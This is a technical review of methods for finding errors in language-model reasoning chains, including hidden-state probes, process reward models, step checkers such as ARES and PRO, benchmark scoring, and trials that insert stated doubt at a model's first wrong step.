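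A separate probe tracks whether the reasoning as a whole has gone wrong. It receives the same list of numbers plus the step probe's score. Training penalizes it when its score is lower than the step probe's, and gives extra weight to the last step, where the label depends on whether the final answer is right. In example chains, its score rose quickly after an error and fell only after several sound steps. The slow fall is useful when later steps build on an earlier error without adding a new one.

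Averaged over all steps, the prefix probe had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.88 for each model. At the last step, where it predicts whether the answer is wrong, its AUROC varied much more, with 0.73 for Llama, 0.81 for Qwen and 0.92 for the distilled DeepSeek-R1. For Llama, 78% of these last-step predictions were correct, but about 73% of its answers were wrong, so predicting that every answer was wrong would have been nearly as accurate.

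### Why the probe misses most early errors

Lu and colleagues divided Llama's chains into thirds and flagged every step with a score above 0.5. The results seem contradictory.

| | Early third | Late third |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.31–0.34 | above 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The probe separated right steps from wrong ones better in the early third, but it caught far fewer of the wrong ones there, mainly because early errors are rarer. Precision was about 0.75 throughout. Judging from these figures, roughly one early step in eight was wrong, compared with more than half of late steps.

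A score of 0.5 means that a step is as likely to be wrong as right, and reaching it takes much stronger evidence when errors are rare. Suppose a pattern of activations is six times as common in wrong steps as in right ones. If 12% of steps are wrong, a step with this pattern has a 45% chance of being wrong and falls below the threshold. If 55% are wrong, the chance rises to 88%. Because errors were rarer in early steps, the fixed threshold required stronger evidence to flag them than to flag late ones. By the same calculation, the probe flagged only a few percent of the correct early steps but about a third of the correct late ones.

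High recall late in a chain does little to stop an error from spreading. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe would miss about two thirds of early errors, when an intervention could save the most work. A lower threshold for early steps would catch more of them but also flag more correct steps. If the scores of right and wrong steps follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 allows 80% recall with a false-alarm rate of about 19%. At an error rate of 12%, only about 37% of flags would be correct, and the share would be lower for a monitor that looks only for first errors.

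### Comparison with stated confidence

Two of the models that Lu and colleagues probed, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are also among those Theron asked for a percentage after every step.

| AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Step probe (Lu and colleagues) | 0.878 | 0.867 |
| Stated on-track confidence, all steps (Theron) | 0.600 | 0.508 |
| Stated on-track confidence, within step position (Theron) | 0.561 | 0.537 |

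The probes did far better, but the results aren't directly comparable. Theron used mathematics problems that the models sometimes solved. Lu and colleagues used both questions that require several linked facts and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and they didn't select for problems the models could solve. Some of their wrong steps may therefore be easier to detect because they come from attempts at problems the models had no chance of solving.

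The labels may also be biased, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them after learning whether the final answer was right. When the answer was wrong, its instructions required it to find the step where the reasoning went wrong. Knowing the outcome could make it harsher on steps in failed chains, and a probe could then score well just by recognizing failed chains. Human reviewers agreed with more than 96% of the labels they checked, but filters had already removed inconsistent chains. Theron's judge also knew the right answer, so this concern applies to both studies.

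Lu and colleagues also report no baseline that uses only a step's position. In their data, knowing only which third a step came from would give an AUROC of about 0.7, if the thirds contain equal numbers of steps. But position can't explain most of the probe's success, because the probe's AUROC was 0.89 among early steps alone and 0.82 among late ones.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's activations at the end of its solutions to 100 mathematics problems. On its solutions to 200 other problems, the probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence and 0.82 for agreement among five samples. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. The probe's AUROC was lower for the two models in the table above,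 at 0.81 for Llama and 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are for whole solutions, so they don't show that a probe would find the wrong step.

### A test against solution length

Finding the step that ruins a solution has proved much harder. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled continuations from about every second step and looked for the point of no return, the step from which the continuations' success rate never again rose above 10%.

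The baseline for the probes was a rule that uses only the length of a solution and picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within two steps of the target. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained specifically on this task did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the larger model, the only probe tested did worse than the rule in all five runs.

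The length rule does well because points of no return tend to come late. The typical one was 70% to 75% of the way through, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that most first errors came in the first 30%. The point of no return can come later than the first error because a model may still recover after an error.

Subhnil and colleagues think noisy labels may be obscuring some of the signal, since each success rate was estimated from only 4 to 16 continuations. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the length rule in one of two training settings, so the activations probably contain some information about the target that length does not provide.

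Another of their probes predicted whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe was worse at spotting the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions when a single step had ruined them. It gave at least a 50% chance of being right to 81% of the wrong solutions with such a point of no return partway through, compared with 47% of those that could have been rescued at any point. Wrong answers were a minority in its data, so this threshold again understates the probe's ability.

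### Whether probes work on new tasks

In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, presented at the AAAI conference, Chen, Hu and Hong (2026) probed attention heads, the parts of each layer that collect information from earlier tokens. They trained the probes on correct solutions and on wrong alternatives to each step, which GPT-4o wrote. Probes on the best single heads told right steps from wrong ones with up to 85% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The probes could have achieved some of this accuracy by recognizing GPT-4o's style, since the probed model hadn't made the mistakes itself.

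Chen and colleagues combined the best heads into a confidence score. They compared it with stated confidence on answers to short questions, not on reasoning steps. On one set, WikiQA, the score for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a calibration error of 0.037 and an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.254 and 0.64 for stated confidence.

They then used a step-level version of the score to choose between candidate steps as the model reasoned. On five problem sets, three of which weren't in the training data, average accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 68.2% to 71.5% for the 70-billion-parameter version. A majority vote over several full solutions reached 52.7% and 70.6%, so the gain attributable to the probe is small. Final accuracy is also only an indirect test of whether the score identifies wrong steps on new tasks.

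Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, tested whether a probe trained on mathematics also works on other tasks. They trained a probe with fewer than 10 million parameters on about 32,000 of Qwen3-8B's mathematics solutions, then applied it to steps in planning problems and factual questions. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which for random guessing is about equal to the share of steps that are wrong. On mathematics, the probe scored 0.50, compared with 0.13 for guessing. On the new tasks, it averaged 0.67, compared with 0.37 for guessing and at most 0.42 for methods that need no training, such as semantic entropy. The planning scores were high partly because about half of the steps were wrong, but the probe also did well where errors were rare, scoring 0.38 on one set of factual questions, compared with 0.12 for guessing.

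The labels for this version came from Qwen3-8B itself, which judged its own steps with access to the correct answer. They worked about as well as labels from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Training on more varied problems also improved transfer.

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, got a much worse result. Their usable detector beat the alternatives on familiar data but performed far worse on new models and datasets. A version that transferred well needed to know which steps were correct in the solution it was checking, so it can't serve as a monitor. Ni and colleagues may have got better results partly because they trained a new probe for each model and changed only the task. One model's activations generally don't mean the same thing as another's. This also means that only someone with access to a model's internals can build a probe for it. For closed models, that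 is usually the developer.

### Knowledge of an error or signs of difficulty

A probe could achieve a higher AUROC by detecting either that a step is false or that the problem is hard for the model. Only the first would help to locate an error.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) provide the strongest evidence that activations can reflect an error itself in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They gave five small models pairs of multi-step arithmetic problems that differed only in whether an earlier answer was correct, so both versions were equally difficult. Probes told the two versions apart with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, and above 0.91 for kinds of error they weren't trained on, including off-by-one answers. No measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.70.

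But the researchers had inserted these errors, and in the Sudoku experiment by Wu, Kapur and colleagues, models recognized inserted errors far more often than their own. The probes also couldn't predict whether an inserted error would make a right final answer wrong (AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.53), so a monitor built on them would flag harmless errors as readily as those that change the final answer.

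For natural errors, problem difficulty seems to explain much of the results. Yuan and colleagues found that activations at the end of the first step predicted a wrong final answer with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a simple classifier using the step's text. They take this as a sign that the model is aware of its errors from the start. But if the first error comes in a later step, the activations can't reflect knowledge of it. A hard problem or an unpromising approach would produce the same result.

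To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problems. The average suspicion score was higher for the wrong solutions in all four ordinary models they tested. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5-3B (0.48 against 0.28) than for the 14-billion-parameter version (0.50 against 0.45). A distilled DeepSeek-R1 showed no such difference, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions.

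A selection test suggests that the remaining signal is weak. Yuan and colleagues sampled 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one that the probe rated least suspicious. For Qwen2.5-3B, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88% of problems. The probe's AUROC of 0.95 came from comparisons across different problems. Among solutions to the same problem, where it could not use differences in difficulty, the probe did little better than a random choice.

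Activations can also contain the right answer when the text is wrong. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied activations from single tokens of written reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this often produced the right answer even when the original reasoning was wrong. This doesn't establish that error probes use the information needed to correct a mistake.

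Theron's matched design would be a better test because it pairs each wrong step with a correct step at the same position in another solution to the same problem. A probe that still separated these pairs would be responding to more than difficulty or position. Nobody appears to have published results from this test on natural errors.

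## Tests of separate checkers and the search for the first error

Unlike a probe, a separate checker needs only the written reasoning, but even that may be unavailable for closed models. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, OpenAI and Google gave developers only summaries of their models' reasoning. Most tests of checkers therefore use solutions by open models or solutions written for the test.

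### What a process reward model's score means

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. The training labels can come from people, as in PRM800K, the 2023 collection of labeled GPT-4 solutions. Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd (2024) labels each step automatically by how often solutions continued from that step reach the right answer.

A checker trained on human labels estimates whether a person would call the step correct, while one trained on rollouts estimates the chance that the solution will reach the right answer, which also depends on the model that finishes it. Suppose a solution contains the step 12 × 15 = 170, and a strong model still reaches the right answer in 80% of its continuations but a weak one in 5%. The ideal rollout-based score for the step is then 0.80 with the strong model and 0.05 with the weak one, although a person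 would mark the step wrong in both cases.

### How benchmarks score the search

ProcessBench gives a checker a problem and a numbered solution, and asks for the first wrong step or a statement that there is none. For the pencil solution, "step 2" earns no credit, even though the value in step 2 is wrong. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three ways to fail: accepting a flawed solution, naming the wrong step in one, and rejecting a sound solution. If A is the accuracy on flawed solutions and B the accuracy on sound ones, the benchmark's score is their harmonic mean:

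F1 = 2AB / (A + B)

A checker that finds 60% of the first errors and accepts 90% of the error-free solutions scores 72%, while one that never reports an error scores zero.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) turns step scores into an answer by choosing the first step that scores below 0.5. Under this rule, a single false alarm before the error makes the answer wrong. Theron calculates that a checker with a 5% false-alarm rate per step has a 77% chance of reaching an error at step 6 without an earlier false alarm. For an error at step 20, the chance would be 38%.

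DeltaBench contains much longer reasoning, often more than 100 steps per problem. Its labels apply to whole sections instead of sentences, and Chen and colleagues point out that the labels omit mistakes the model later corrected. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) scores checkers on DeltaBench with macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for wrong steps and the F1 for right ones. Giving every step the same verdict earns about 42% on the paper's DeltaBench sample, so a score in the 40s may not show that a checker can tell wrong steps from right ones.

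Early general-purpose models missed many errors. Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, accepted 98% of the correct solutions to ProcessBench's grade-school problems but found the first error in only 46% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 63%. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and presents a method, PRO, that raised the same model's F1 to 79%. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, PRO reached 87%.

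Specialized checkers still depend heavily on good labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the strongest checker overall was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on large-scale step labels. A checker trained on pseudo-labels, which stand in for real step labels, had a very low F1.

### Whether the scores are probabilities

A checker can rank steps well without giving usable probabilities. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The order and the AUROC stay the same, but at most one of the two sets can be calibrated. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that leading process reward models often overestimate the chance that a partial solution will succeed. The score was meant to determine how many further attempts a problem needs, so an overestimate means stopping too soon.

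*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) measures this bias by comparing scores with the success rates of rollouts. It uses the Brier score and a "positive" version that counts only overestimates. Suppose a checker gives two prefixes 0.9 and 0.4, and rollouts from each succeed 60% of the time. The squared errors are 0.09 and 0.04, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.065. The positive version counts the underestimate as zero, so the average is 0.045.

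General-purpose models that judge steps can have the opposite bias. *LUCID* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge steps from PRM800K. In the first fifth of a solution, the share of steps the model judged sound was 2.7 percentage points too high. In the last fifth, it judged 59.9% of steps sound, although about 92% were. It therefore rejected 40% of those steps when only about 8% were unsound, so at most a fifth of its rejections could have been correct.

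*LUCID* gives three reasons for this late harshness: doubt builds up over a long context, the model confuses a step's soundness with its closeness to the final answer, and later steps are longer and more complex. Correcting for this through the prompt cut the calibration gap nearly ninefold and raised the F1 for unsound steps by almost a third. It fixed about two thirds of the initial mistakes in the last fifth of solutions, but fewer than a third of those in the first fifth, where early warning matters most.

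### How an earlier error misleads a checker

You et al. illustrate the problem with an algebra exercise that gives x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The first line of the solution has 3/5 instead of 2/5. The second line is 5x = 9x − 20, although even the miscopied equation gives 5x = 9x − 21. The third line, x = 5, follows correctly from the second, but the right answer is 14. A checker that reads all three lines together may accept the third because the faulty second line supports it.

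You and colleagues want a checker to reject inherited errors like this one, so their method, ARES, lets a step count as support for later ones only as far as it is sound itself. It works through the solution as follows:

1. Start with the claims given in the problem, keeping each with a preset probability (95% in the main experiments).
2. Ask a language model how likely the next step is to follow from the claims kept so far, and record the answer.
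3. Keep the step with that probability, otherwise drop it, and move on to the next one.

The method repeats this N times. The score of a step is the average of its recorded answers:

score of step k = (1/N) × Σ P(step k follows from the claims kept in run i)

Suppose the judge gives 12 × 15 = 170 a probability of 0.10, so the claim is kept in a tenth of the runs. If the judge gives 170 − 30 = 140 a probability of 0.95 when the first claim is kept and 0 when it isn't, the second step scores 0.095. By the same rule, 140 / 5 = 28 scores 0.09. Steps that inherit an error therefore get low scores, whereas checking each step against all the earlier text would give the last two 0.95. The method doesn't use later steps, so it could run while a model is still writing.

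ARES comes with a guarantee about the number of runs. For a solution with m steps, if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within ε of the value that infinitely many runs would give. Ten steps with δ = ε = 0.1 need 265 runs. Reusing earlier answers kept the actual number of samples to between 3% and 31% of the bound, and allowing an error of 0.4, which takes only 17 runs, lowered macro-F1 by less than 5 points.

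The guarantee covers only sampling error. If the judge consistently computes 12 × 15 as 170, more runs will estimate its verdict more precisely but won't correct the mistake.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ARES averaged a macro-F1 of 72.1% over four test sets, about 8 points higher than the average found by taking the best rival on each set. The table compares ARES with two simpler ways of using the same model.

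| Test set | ARES | Each step against all earlier text | Whole chain at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 64.0% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| DeltaBench (long reasoning) | 70.8% | 69.9% | 38.1% |
| ClaimTrees (synthetic logic) | 90.3% | 49.1% | 62.8% |
| CaptainCookRecipes (recipe steps) | 63.3% | 42.8% | 53.0% |

Most of ARES's advantage comes from the two datasets that You et al. built to contain inherited errors. In ClaimTrees, a solution follows rules such as "from H3, derive AZ", but one rule it uses doesn't exist, so the steps after it lack support. ARES kept its macro-F1 at 89% or more on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%. On DeltaBench, ARES beat the plain check against earlier text by one point. You et al. explain that natural reasoning contains few inherited errors and that annotators don't always mark them.

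ARES's results also depend on the model used as the judge. With the small model Qwen3-4B, which tended to accept any next step, ARES averaged only 59% and scored best on only one of the four sets. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, ARES scored 73% on ten-step ClaimTrees chains, compared with 59% for that model's ordinary scores, but showed no gain on PRMBench. ARES thus mainly fixes the handling of inherited errors and can't give a judge the ability to recognize a bad inference.

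### Where an error begins and where it shows

A checker can also miss an error when it occurs and flag only a later consequence. Wang and colleagues give a medical example about a boy with type 1 diabetes. The second step makes an unsupported causal claim, and the next two steps, on genes and immune cells, sound reasonable. Only the fifth contains an obvious mistake, "furosemide-producing beta cells" (furosemide is a diuretic, and beta cells produce insulin). A method that checks forward from the start flagged step 5, while PRO flagged step 2, which was the labeled error.

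PRO checks whether each step follows from the problem and the accepted steps before it, and whether it supports the next step. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits it and the next step into smaller pieces and checks again. If a problem remains, a language model proposes up to five steps that might be the source. PRO rewrites each of these steps, tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency, and has the model choose among them.

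Two theorems support adding the forward-looking test. The first states that adding it never delays the first alarm and sometimes makes it earlier. The second states that two solutions can get identical results on the backward-looking test but different results on the forward-looking one, so no rule based only on the backward-looking test can always find the earliest point at which either test fails.

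Both results follow almost directly from the definitions. Adding a second reason to raise an alarm can't delay the first alarm, but an earlier alarm may be false. The theorems also concern the point where an inconsistency becomes visible, not the true source of the error. The forward-looking test doesn't help when later steps follow correctly from an error. For example, the incorrect step 12 × 15 = 170 fully supports 170 − 30 = 140, so only the backward-looking test can catch the error.

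The table compares PRO with Graph of Verification (GoV), which checks forward only. The scores are F1 for locating the first error, calculated from the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report.

| Judge | Grade-school maths: GoV | Grade-school maths: PRO | Medicine: GoV | Medicine: PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.3% | 79.1% | 41.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1% | 83.2% | 42.5% | 50.0% |
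| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.8% | 87.4% | 43.0% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.1% | 80.1% | 21.8% | 41.3% |

The two methods are nearly tied on mathematics, where the test uses the 400 easiest ProcessBench solutions. With DeepSeek-V3.2, they differ by about two solutions. PRO does clearly better in medicine, though it also rejects more sound reasoning. With Qwen2.5-32B, it located 40% of the errors, compared with 28% for the other method, but rejected 29% of the sound chains, compared with 18%. The researchers inserted the medical errors themselves, and inserted errors can be easier to recognize than natural ones.

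A synthetic arithmetic task gives better evidence that distance matters. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B check sums over number triangles of increasing depth. At depth 2, PRO scored slightly lower than GoV (98.4 against 99.4), but at depth 8, where errors could spread further, it scored higher (56.5 against 46.6).

PRO's final comparison of candidates matters more than its forward-looking test. On ProcessBench with Qwen2.5-32B, removing the comparison lowered F1 from 79% to 58%, while removing the forward-looking test lowered it to 69%. The comparison uses the whole finished solution, so PRO is better suited to diagnosing a failure afterwards than to stopping a chain at its first mistake.

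### When a false alarm spreads

When a checker wrongly rejects a step, distrusting everything that depends on that step can mean distrusting correct steps too. Chen and colleagues' system, ReasonDiag, splits reasoning into sentences and has GPT-5 identify the premises of each one. The system searches the web for evidence on factual claims. For logical claims, it translates the sentence and its premises into formulas and uses a solver, a program for formal logic, to test whether they are consistent.

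In a test on 13 DeltaBench chains, with 1,171 checkable sentences that human annotators had labeled individually, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a yes-or-no prompt caught 66% of the errors with a precision of 43%, and had a higher F1 (0.47 against 0.39). ReasonDiag's low precision is partly deliberate, because it flags a claim whenever the evidence is conflicting or missing and leaves the final decision to the user.

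Earlier flags led to 44% of the checker's false alarms. In one chain, the model correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. The checker found a related but different claim through web search and treated it as a refutation. That flag led to a run of 18 flagged sentences, and the same chain contained another run of 98.

ARES can have the same problem. If its judge gives a true claim a probability of 0.2, the claim is missing from 80% of the runs, and every step that needs it will score low. A long series of low scores is therefore weak evidence of many errors, because it may come from one real error or one mistaken rejection. In both cases, the start of the series is the place to look. ReasonDiag's interface draws the links between steps so that users can trace low scores back to their source.

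One of its test cases shows why the links are useful. Asked about a baseball player's 1977 season, DeepSeek-R1 first recalled some statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the statistics as fact, without new evidence. A checker that judged only the wording of those later steps would have missed the earlier doubt.

### Combining a whole-chain score with the weakest step

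Reasoning models often correct themselves, so a low score for one step doesn't always mean that the solution is bad. ConfFuse, which Zhang, Gao and colleagues presented at the 2026 AAAI conference in *Global-Local Confidence Fusion for Hallucination Detection in Mathematical Reasoning Task*, allows for this by combining two scores:

combined score = 0.75 × whole-chain score + 0.25 × lowest step score

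The step scores come from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The whole-chain score comes from a model that the researchers trained on 55,425 pairs of verdicts. In each pair, the preferred verdict came from a large model that had seen a reference solution, and the rejected one from a small model that had not.

Combining the scores improved F1 modestly. On new solutions to the kinds of problem used in training, the combined score reached an F1 of 0.859, compared with 0.832 for the whole-chain score alone and 0.769 for the step checker alone. On ASDiv, an unfamiliar set of word problems, the corresponding figures were 0.871, 0.855 and 0.802. DeepSeek-R1, used as a judge without this training, scored 0.854 and 0.868 on the two sets, so the main benefit is that much smaller models perform about as well. Training also reduced calibration error somewhat, from 0.083 to 0.066 on ASDiv.

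ConfFuse classifies whole solutions and doesn't locate the first error. Its weights also let a high whole-chain score outweigh a low step score. A chain passes if its combined score is at least 0.5, so one with a whole-chain score of 0.9 and a lowest step score of 0.1 passes with 0.7. That is sensible if the model has corrected the bad step, but the combined score doesn't show whether it did.

### Checking with an answer key

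The best accuracy came from a checker that could see the solution. Theron gave Claude Opus 5.5 the reference solution and the right answer for 200 ProcessBench items. Of the 100 chains with errors, it located the first error exactly in 85 and within one step in another 9. It also recognized 97 of the 100 error-free chains as correct. These results give an F1 of about 91% by ProcessBench's formula.

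That result doesn't measure how well the model would check a solution to a new problem. With a reference solution, a checker can often find an error by looking for the first value that differs, without working out whether the reasoning is valid. A monitor usually has no reference solution, because people rarely need a model to solve a problem when they already have the answer.

Yeadon and colleagues measured how knowing just the final answer affects models' ability to check solutions. Eight models checked 237 physics solutions, first without the answer and then with an answer that the prompt described as correct. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 0.637 to 0.796. The share of flawed solutions in which the models named the exact first error rose less, from 26% to 38%.

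Nearly all the improvement in catching flawed solutions came from solutions with wrong answers, which the models flagged 30 percentage points more often. The models flagged solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning 8 points less often, although there were only 24 of these, so the true change could be zero. Checking only the final answer against the answer key would have given a balanced accuracy of 0.888, higher than the models' average.

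A further experiment gave the models false answer keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the rate at which seven of the models flagged these solutions was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key. In 177 cases, a model without a key had located the first error exactly, but with the false key it passed the solution in 98 of them. When the key contradicted a sound solution, the flag rate rose by 58 percentage points, and 83% of the new flags were on a step before the conclusion. The mismatch at the end thus led the models to find faults in sound steps.

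Even a correct answer key can distort step labels. When the models had the answer, they missed fewer flawed solutions, but the share in which they placed the first error too late rose from 21% to 35%. Other labels made with a key could have the same bias, including those used by Theron and by Lu and colleagues to test other detectors. However, Theron's check against human labels suggests that the bias is small for Claude Opus 5.5 on easier mathematics.

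Without an answer key, the best of the eight models was Claude Fable 5, which flagged 73% of the flawed physics solutions and only 4% of the sound ones. But on solutions with wrong answers, its flag rate fell from 83% without a key to 19% when it was given a false key that matched the wrong answer. The weakest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but also 92% of the sound ones.

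Claude Opus 5.5 also did much worse on a harder task without knowing the outcome. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), it read 30 failed agent runs and 10 decoys. It raised no false alarms on the decoys, but found no mistake in 11 of the failed runs. A human annotator found no mistake in 7 of the same 30 runs and gave the same answer as the model in only 15, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the mistake. Agent runs differ too much from school mathematics to compare these results directly with Theron's figures.

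## Trials that act on low step confidence

Flagging a doubtful step helps only if acting on the flag improves the answer. Acting on it can also seem to help for reasons unrelated to the flag. If a model solves a problem half the time, starting again will correct half of its wrong answers without anyone locating a mistake. A convincing trial therefore has to show that acting on flagged steps works better than using the same amount of computation for extra attempts or longer reasoning, and better than acting on steps flagged at random.

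### Inserting doubt at the first error

Models rarely stated low confidence at their own errors, so in the second half of the study Theron inserted it. Theron took chains with a known first error, cut each one off right after the wrong step, and added both confidence percentages in the usual format. The two numbers were set to 95%, 50% or 10%, or left as the model's own. Another version kept the model's own numbers and added the sentence "Wait, I think Step 3 contains an error", with the number of the wrong step in place of 3. The model then continued each version eight times. There were 80 cut-off chains for each of three models and 25 for Phi-4.

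The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer. In the row marked "with instruction", the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps if the model's on-track rating fell below 50%.

| Text after the wrong step | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own percentages | 21.4% | 13.4% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
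| 50% | 25.9% | 16.1% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| 10%, with instruction | 38.0% | 32.5% | 9.4% | 38.5% |
| Own percentages and "Wait" sentence | 37.0% | 35.2% | 13.3% | 43.0% |

The 10% and 95% versions have the same wrong step, format and number of attempts, so the gap between them (3.7 to 22.5 points without the instruction) comes from the stated doubt rather than from having another try. Qwen recovered in 21.2% of continuations even after a rating of 95%, so another try accounts for most of its successes. Nearly all of Phi-4's successes depended on the stated doubt.

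Most continuations still failed. No version that changed only the percentages and the instruction had a success rate above 38.5%. After a 10% rating with the instruction, 92% of Llama's continuations contained words of reconsideration such as "wait" or "recalculate", but only 32.5% reached the right answer.

Starting over would probably have worked better. Theron's counts imply that Qwen got 61% of its complete attempts at these problems right, Llama 55%, Mistral 42% and Phi-4 60%. The comparison is rough, because the cut-off chains may come disproportionately from the harder problems, and a fresh attempt also has to rewrite the steps before the error. But every version in the trial left the wrong step in the context, where it could keep influencing the model. Theron didn't test deleting the wrong step and sampling a new one, or flagging it several steps late.

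### When a flag does more good than harm

A real detector also flags sound steps. To measure the harm from these false alarms, Theron cut off error-free chains at similar depths and added the same 95% and 10% ratings.

| Without the instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers after 95% on a sound step | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| Right answers after 10% on a sound step | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |
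| Harm, H (points) | 3.5 | 13.0 | 7.6 | 18.1 |
| Benefit at a first error, B (points) | 6.3 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 22.5 |

The instruction to doubt made the models reconsider about as often after sound steps as after wrong ones. Llama reconsidered in 91.7% of continuations from sound steps, almost the same share as from wrong ones, and Phi-4 reconsidered in 83.5% of continuations in both cases.

Suppose a share π of a detector's flags fall on real errors. The average change in accuracy per flag is then

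change = π × B − (1 − π) × H

Flags help on average if this is above zero, which requires a precision of more than

π* = H / (B + H)

At a precision of 40%, Qwen gains 0.4 × 6.3 − 0.6 × 3.5, or about 0.4 points per flag, while Llama loses about 3.7. The break-even precision is 36% for Qwen, 56% for Llama, 67% for Mistral and 45% for Phi-4. With the instruction, it is 28%, 59%, 81% and 21%, in the same order. Phi-4's 21% is uncertain because the harm was measured on only 18 sound chains and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

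Detectors of first errors may well fall short of these precision thresholds. The detector in the earlier example of rare errors had a precision of about 17%, at which Llama would lose about 9 points per flag on average. Lu and colleagues' step probe had a precision of about 75%, which is enough for every case except Mistral with the instruction. But it reached that precision at a cutoff that missed about two thirds of early errors, and Theron measured the benefit only at first errors.

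The thresholds may also be too low, because they are based on comparing a 10% rating with a 95% one. Without a detector, a model would keep its own percentages, and the 10% rating beat those by only 7.4 points for Llama and 1.8 for Mistral. If the harm stays the same, the break-even precision rises to 64% for Llama and 81% for Mistral, even without the instruction. The formula also covers only a single flag, while the risk of a false alarm grows with every step.

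### Branching where entropy is high

GUARD, the method of Zhu and colleagues, needs no stated confidence and no separate detector. It works as follows:

1. At the start of each new step, compare the entropy of the next token with all the token entropies so far in the same solution. If it is above the 90th percentile, intervene.
2. Write three continuations of 200 tokens each. One follows the model's most likely tokens, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:".
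3. Keep the continuation with the lowest average entropy, discard the other two and carry on from there.
4. Once less than a fifth of the token limit remains, stop branching. If the model then writes "Wait", end its reasoning and make it answer.

The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics, science and coding problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The "Longer reasoning" method adds "Wait" to make the model continue.

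| | Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 36.2% (6,600) | 51.3% (6,000) | 61.8% (6,600) |
| Longer reasoning | 38.0% (7,200) | 53.3% (6,800) | 60.2% (7,300) |
| Majority vote of four | 42.6% (24,400) | 53.4% (21,800) | 63.1% (21,800) |
| GUARD | 45.0% (7,300) | 59.8% (6,700) | 71.3% (7,500) |

GUARD beat longer reasoning by 6.5 to 11.1 points at about the same length, and it beat majority voting with about a third of the tokens. However, the majority vote may be a weak baseline, because the paper reports a temperature of zero for all its experiments, which makes repeated samples nearly identical. The vote's scores do still differ from those of the model alone.

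Much of the gain depends on the last rule, the late cut-off, which does not involve finding errors. When Zhu and colleagues removed it from the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 59.8% to 53.0% and the average length rose to 7,900 tokens. Without the cut-off, branching was only 1.7 points more accurate than the model alone, and no better than longer reasoning, which used fewer tokens. Many of the failed solutions probably hit the 10,000-token limit before reaching an answer. Forcing an answer at 8,000 tokens gives such solutions some chance of being right.

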